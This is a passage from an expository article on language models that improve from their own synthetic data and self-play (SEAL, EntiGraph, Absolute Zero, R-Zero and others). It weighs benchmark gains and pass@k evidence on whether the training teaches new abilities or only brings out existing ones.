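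SEAL's text worked at least as well as GPT-4.1's, so the gain doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. The facts came from the passages, and the model put them into a form that was easier to learn from. Part of the gain may still be elicitation, because Qwen had probably seen much of Wikipedia in pretraining and may have stored some of these facts without being able to recall them. The outer loop needs questions with known answers, so people supplied the standard for judging self-edits. When the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

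*EntiGraph*, the method in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document and then write many texts about how they are connected. After training on 455 million tokens of such text about 265 articles and books, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of four-choice questions about them without seeing the originals, up from 39.5%. Up to that amount of training text, each doubling raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Plain paraphrases helped much less, so the model seems to need the same facts in varied contexts, not just in new words.

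GPT-4 wrote that material. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis that builds on this work, Yang (2026) asks whether the improvement was real learning or "merely distillation from a stronger teacher". SEAL suggests that at least some of it was learning, since even the untrained Qwen model's self-edits added six or seven points without a teacher.

### Getting more from the same text

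Yang's next experiment tested synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method that uses no stronger teacher and no documents from outside the original pretraining text. The method first finds pairs of documents in that text on similar topics, then trains a model to write one document in each pair when given the other. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection. Given a research paper, for example, it might write a programming tutorial. Pretraining uses both these new documents and the originals.

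The experiment compared three models that used the same amount of computing. One trained repeatedly on a limited collection of text, one trained on the same text plus the synthetic documents, and one had 20 times as much real text. The synthetic documents gave a 3-billion-parameter model about 43% of the improvement in question-answering accuracy that came from the extra real text, and a 6-billion-parameter model 58%. The synthetic documents contained some factual errors, though fewer when Yang ran the method on a larger scale.

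This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The original documents limit what any model can learn from them, but a model that only rereads them doesn't reach that limit. Here the synthetic text made connections between documents explicit, and the model learned more from the same collection. "Elicitation" is a poor name for this, because the ordinary model had not learned the extra material.

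Yang still regards fine-tuning on small datasets as elicitation. In an experiment in the same chapter of the thesis, fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked examples turns a pretrained model into a competitive reasoning model. That is far too few examples to teach it mathematics, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

### Checking answers by running code

Self-made data can teach a model new skills as well as new facts. For skills, the outside help can be a check on the model's answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent programming puzzles and try to solve them, and ran Python to check its solutions.

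Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second number, and proposes the input [5, 2, 9]. Python runs the program twice and returns 5 both times, so the puzzle is valid. In a deduction puzzle, the model gets the program and the list and must predict the 5. In an abduction puzzle, it gets the program and the 5 and must find any list that produces it, such as [1, 5, 7]. In an induction puzzle, it gets some inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program, which Python then tests on further inputs.

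The same model proposes and solves the puzzles, and it earns a reward for each role. A correct solution earns 1. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that solve a puzzle, proposing that puzzle earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, while one that it always or never solves scores 0. The process started with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

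The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Bigger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Learning to propose puzzles added only 1.4 points for the general Qwen2.5 model, which scored 46.8% with the full method and 45.4% when Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve them.

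Some of this improvement probably comes from elicitation, meaning that training brought out abilities the models already had. The Coder model improved most in mathematics, from 23.9% to 39.1%, though it had practised only on code, and Qwen models can gain over 20 points in mathematics even from random rewards. The general model's 46.8% also nearly matches the 46.7% of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points. Running programs in Python does give a model information it may not already have, because it sees what they return, but these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from that information and how much from existing abilities.

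*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) checks the model's work with a program that solves optimization problems. The model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.1% without training in the problem-solving role. With a simpler, two-valued reward, it averaged 68.0%, so the benefit of an outside check also depends on how the reward uses it.

### The same loop with a majority vote

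Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, ran a similar loop without an outside check. Two copies of a base model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes a mathematics problem, the Solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

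minus a penalty for problems that resemble one another. It is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on problems with three to seven matching answers, with the same majority-vote reward as in test-time reinforcement learning. A badly worded problem can divide the vote just as a hard one does, and the Challenger's reward can't tell them apart.

R-Zero at first raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven mathematics tests, while a version trained with Absolute Zero reached 46.4%. The comparison favors R-Zero because it practiced mathematics, while Absolute Zero practiced code. R-Zero's gains didn't last. The table shows its results over four rounds, with the labels checked against answers from Google's Gemini, and includes a variant in which one model played both roles.

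| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

The problems got harder, so the majority answer was wrong more often. But wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half its labels were right, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made text also reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases.

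Using one model for both roles made the labels worse from the start, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions were still improving on puzzles like their own after 200 training steps, probably because the model's confidence doesn't affect what Python returns.

### Pass@k as a test of new ability

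Zhao and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, so their scores can't show whether the starting model would have solved the same problems with more attempts. Pass@k can show this because it measures the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

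Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one and worse at the other:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is better for a user who asks once, but the old model is better for a user who can make 256 attempts and recognize a correct answer. Training that only sharpens a model should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k at large $k$ unchanged or lower. If training teaches the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, pass@k at large $k$ should rise too.

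In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but that the base models matched or overtook the trained ones when given enough samples. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. The rewards in these experiments came from correct answers, so the result is even more of a challenge for methods in which the model supplies its own rewards.

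Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically replaced the frozen copy in the KL penalty with the current model, so the penalty no longer tied the model to its starting point. The trained model solved some kinds of problem on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. Gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, but pass@k at large $k$ did not improve on some mathematics tests.

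Neither result settles the matter, because the answer depends on $k$, the number of samples. If a model gives a correct solution once in a million samples, 256 samples will almost certainly miss it and ten million will almost certainly include it. The model can generate the solution, but hardly anyone would ever see it. A run of 256 failures shows only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%.

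A high pass@k can also overstate what a model can do. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of its problems within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues' finding counts as hidden ability only if the rare correct answers come from sound reasoning. They read some of the solutions to hard problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems.

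### Self-training on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) applies the same test to a model that learns only from its own verdicts. The study used puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both liars", for instance, she must be lying and Bob must be truthful. Puzzles with more people are harder.

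Chat models from Google's Gemma 3 family wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as right or wrong only if enough of the verdicts agreed, usually 60%. Each model then trained with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

The 1-billion-parameter model improved with only one of the four cutoffs tried, from 7.8% to 8.4%, and got worse with the other three. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 40.7%. It also improved on puzzles with six to eight people, from 10.3% to 17.5%, although it had not trained on any puzzles that hard.

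The models' verdicts help explain the difference. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the smaller model approved 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information. The larger model approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Its signal was still weak, but collecting repeated verdicts and applying a cutoff made it more useful.

True labels worked better than the model's own verdicts. With true labels, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 46.6% after one round and 53.3% after a second round on harder puzzles, compared with at most 44.8% with its own verdicts. Self-training was still good preparation, because a first round with the model's own verdicts followed by one with true labels also reached 53.3%. The 12-billion-parameter model did almost as well with its own verdicts, scoring 52.8% when it could revise the solutions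 it had rejected, compared with 53.6% with true labels.

Over three rounds of self-training on the easy puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the training mainly sharpened what the model could already do. They are probably right, but pass@32 is weak evidence here because a puzzle with $n$ people has only $2^n$ possible answers, so random guessing would solve about 60% of the test puzzles within 32 tries. Pass@32 also stayed level on 500 problems from MATH, where guessing helps much less, but it started at 93.8%, which left little room for improvement.

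### Storing the results of a search

Pass@k counts independent attempts, but a search can build on partial results. If a proof needs ten steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right, it would need about ten billion attempts at the whole proof. With a checker that can confirm each step as the model finds it, the model would need only about 100 attempts at single steps.

Training on a finished proof makes its steps more probable, so the next search starts from a better model. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by searching for good moves and training on the results. After many rounds, a model could solve a problem on its first attempt that the original version would not have solved in any realistic number of samples. The model would have learned something new, even if it received no new facts and the task was simple.

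Training doesn't always extend what a search can find. In another experiment from Yang's thesis, a model proposed changes to AI training methods, and a program ran them as code and measured how well they worked. Reinforcement learning on these measurements improved the average idea but not the best one. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with pass@k, and it appeared here even though the reward came from real experiments.

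In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a widely used proof checker and its library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Search with a proof checker can thus reach results found in no training text. This doesn't show that self-training produced the ability, because Claude had also learned from much human mathematics and Alpöge had guided its approach.
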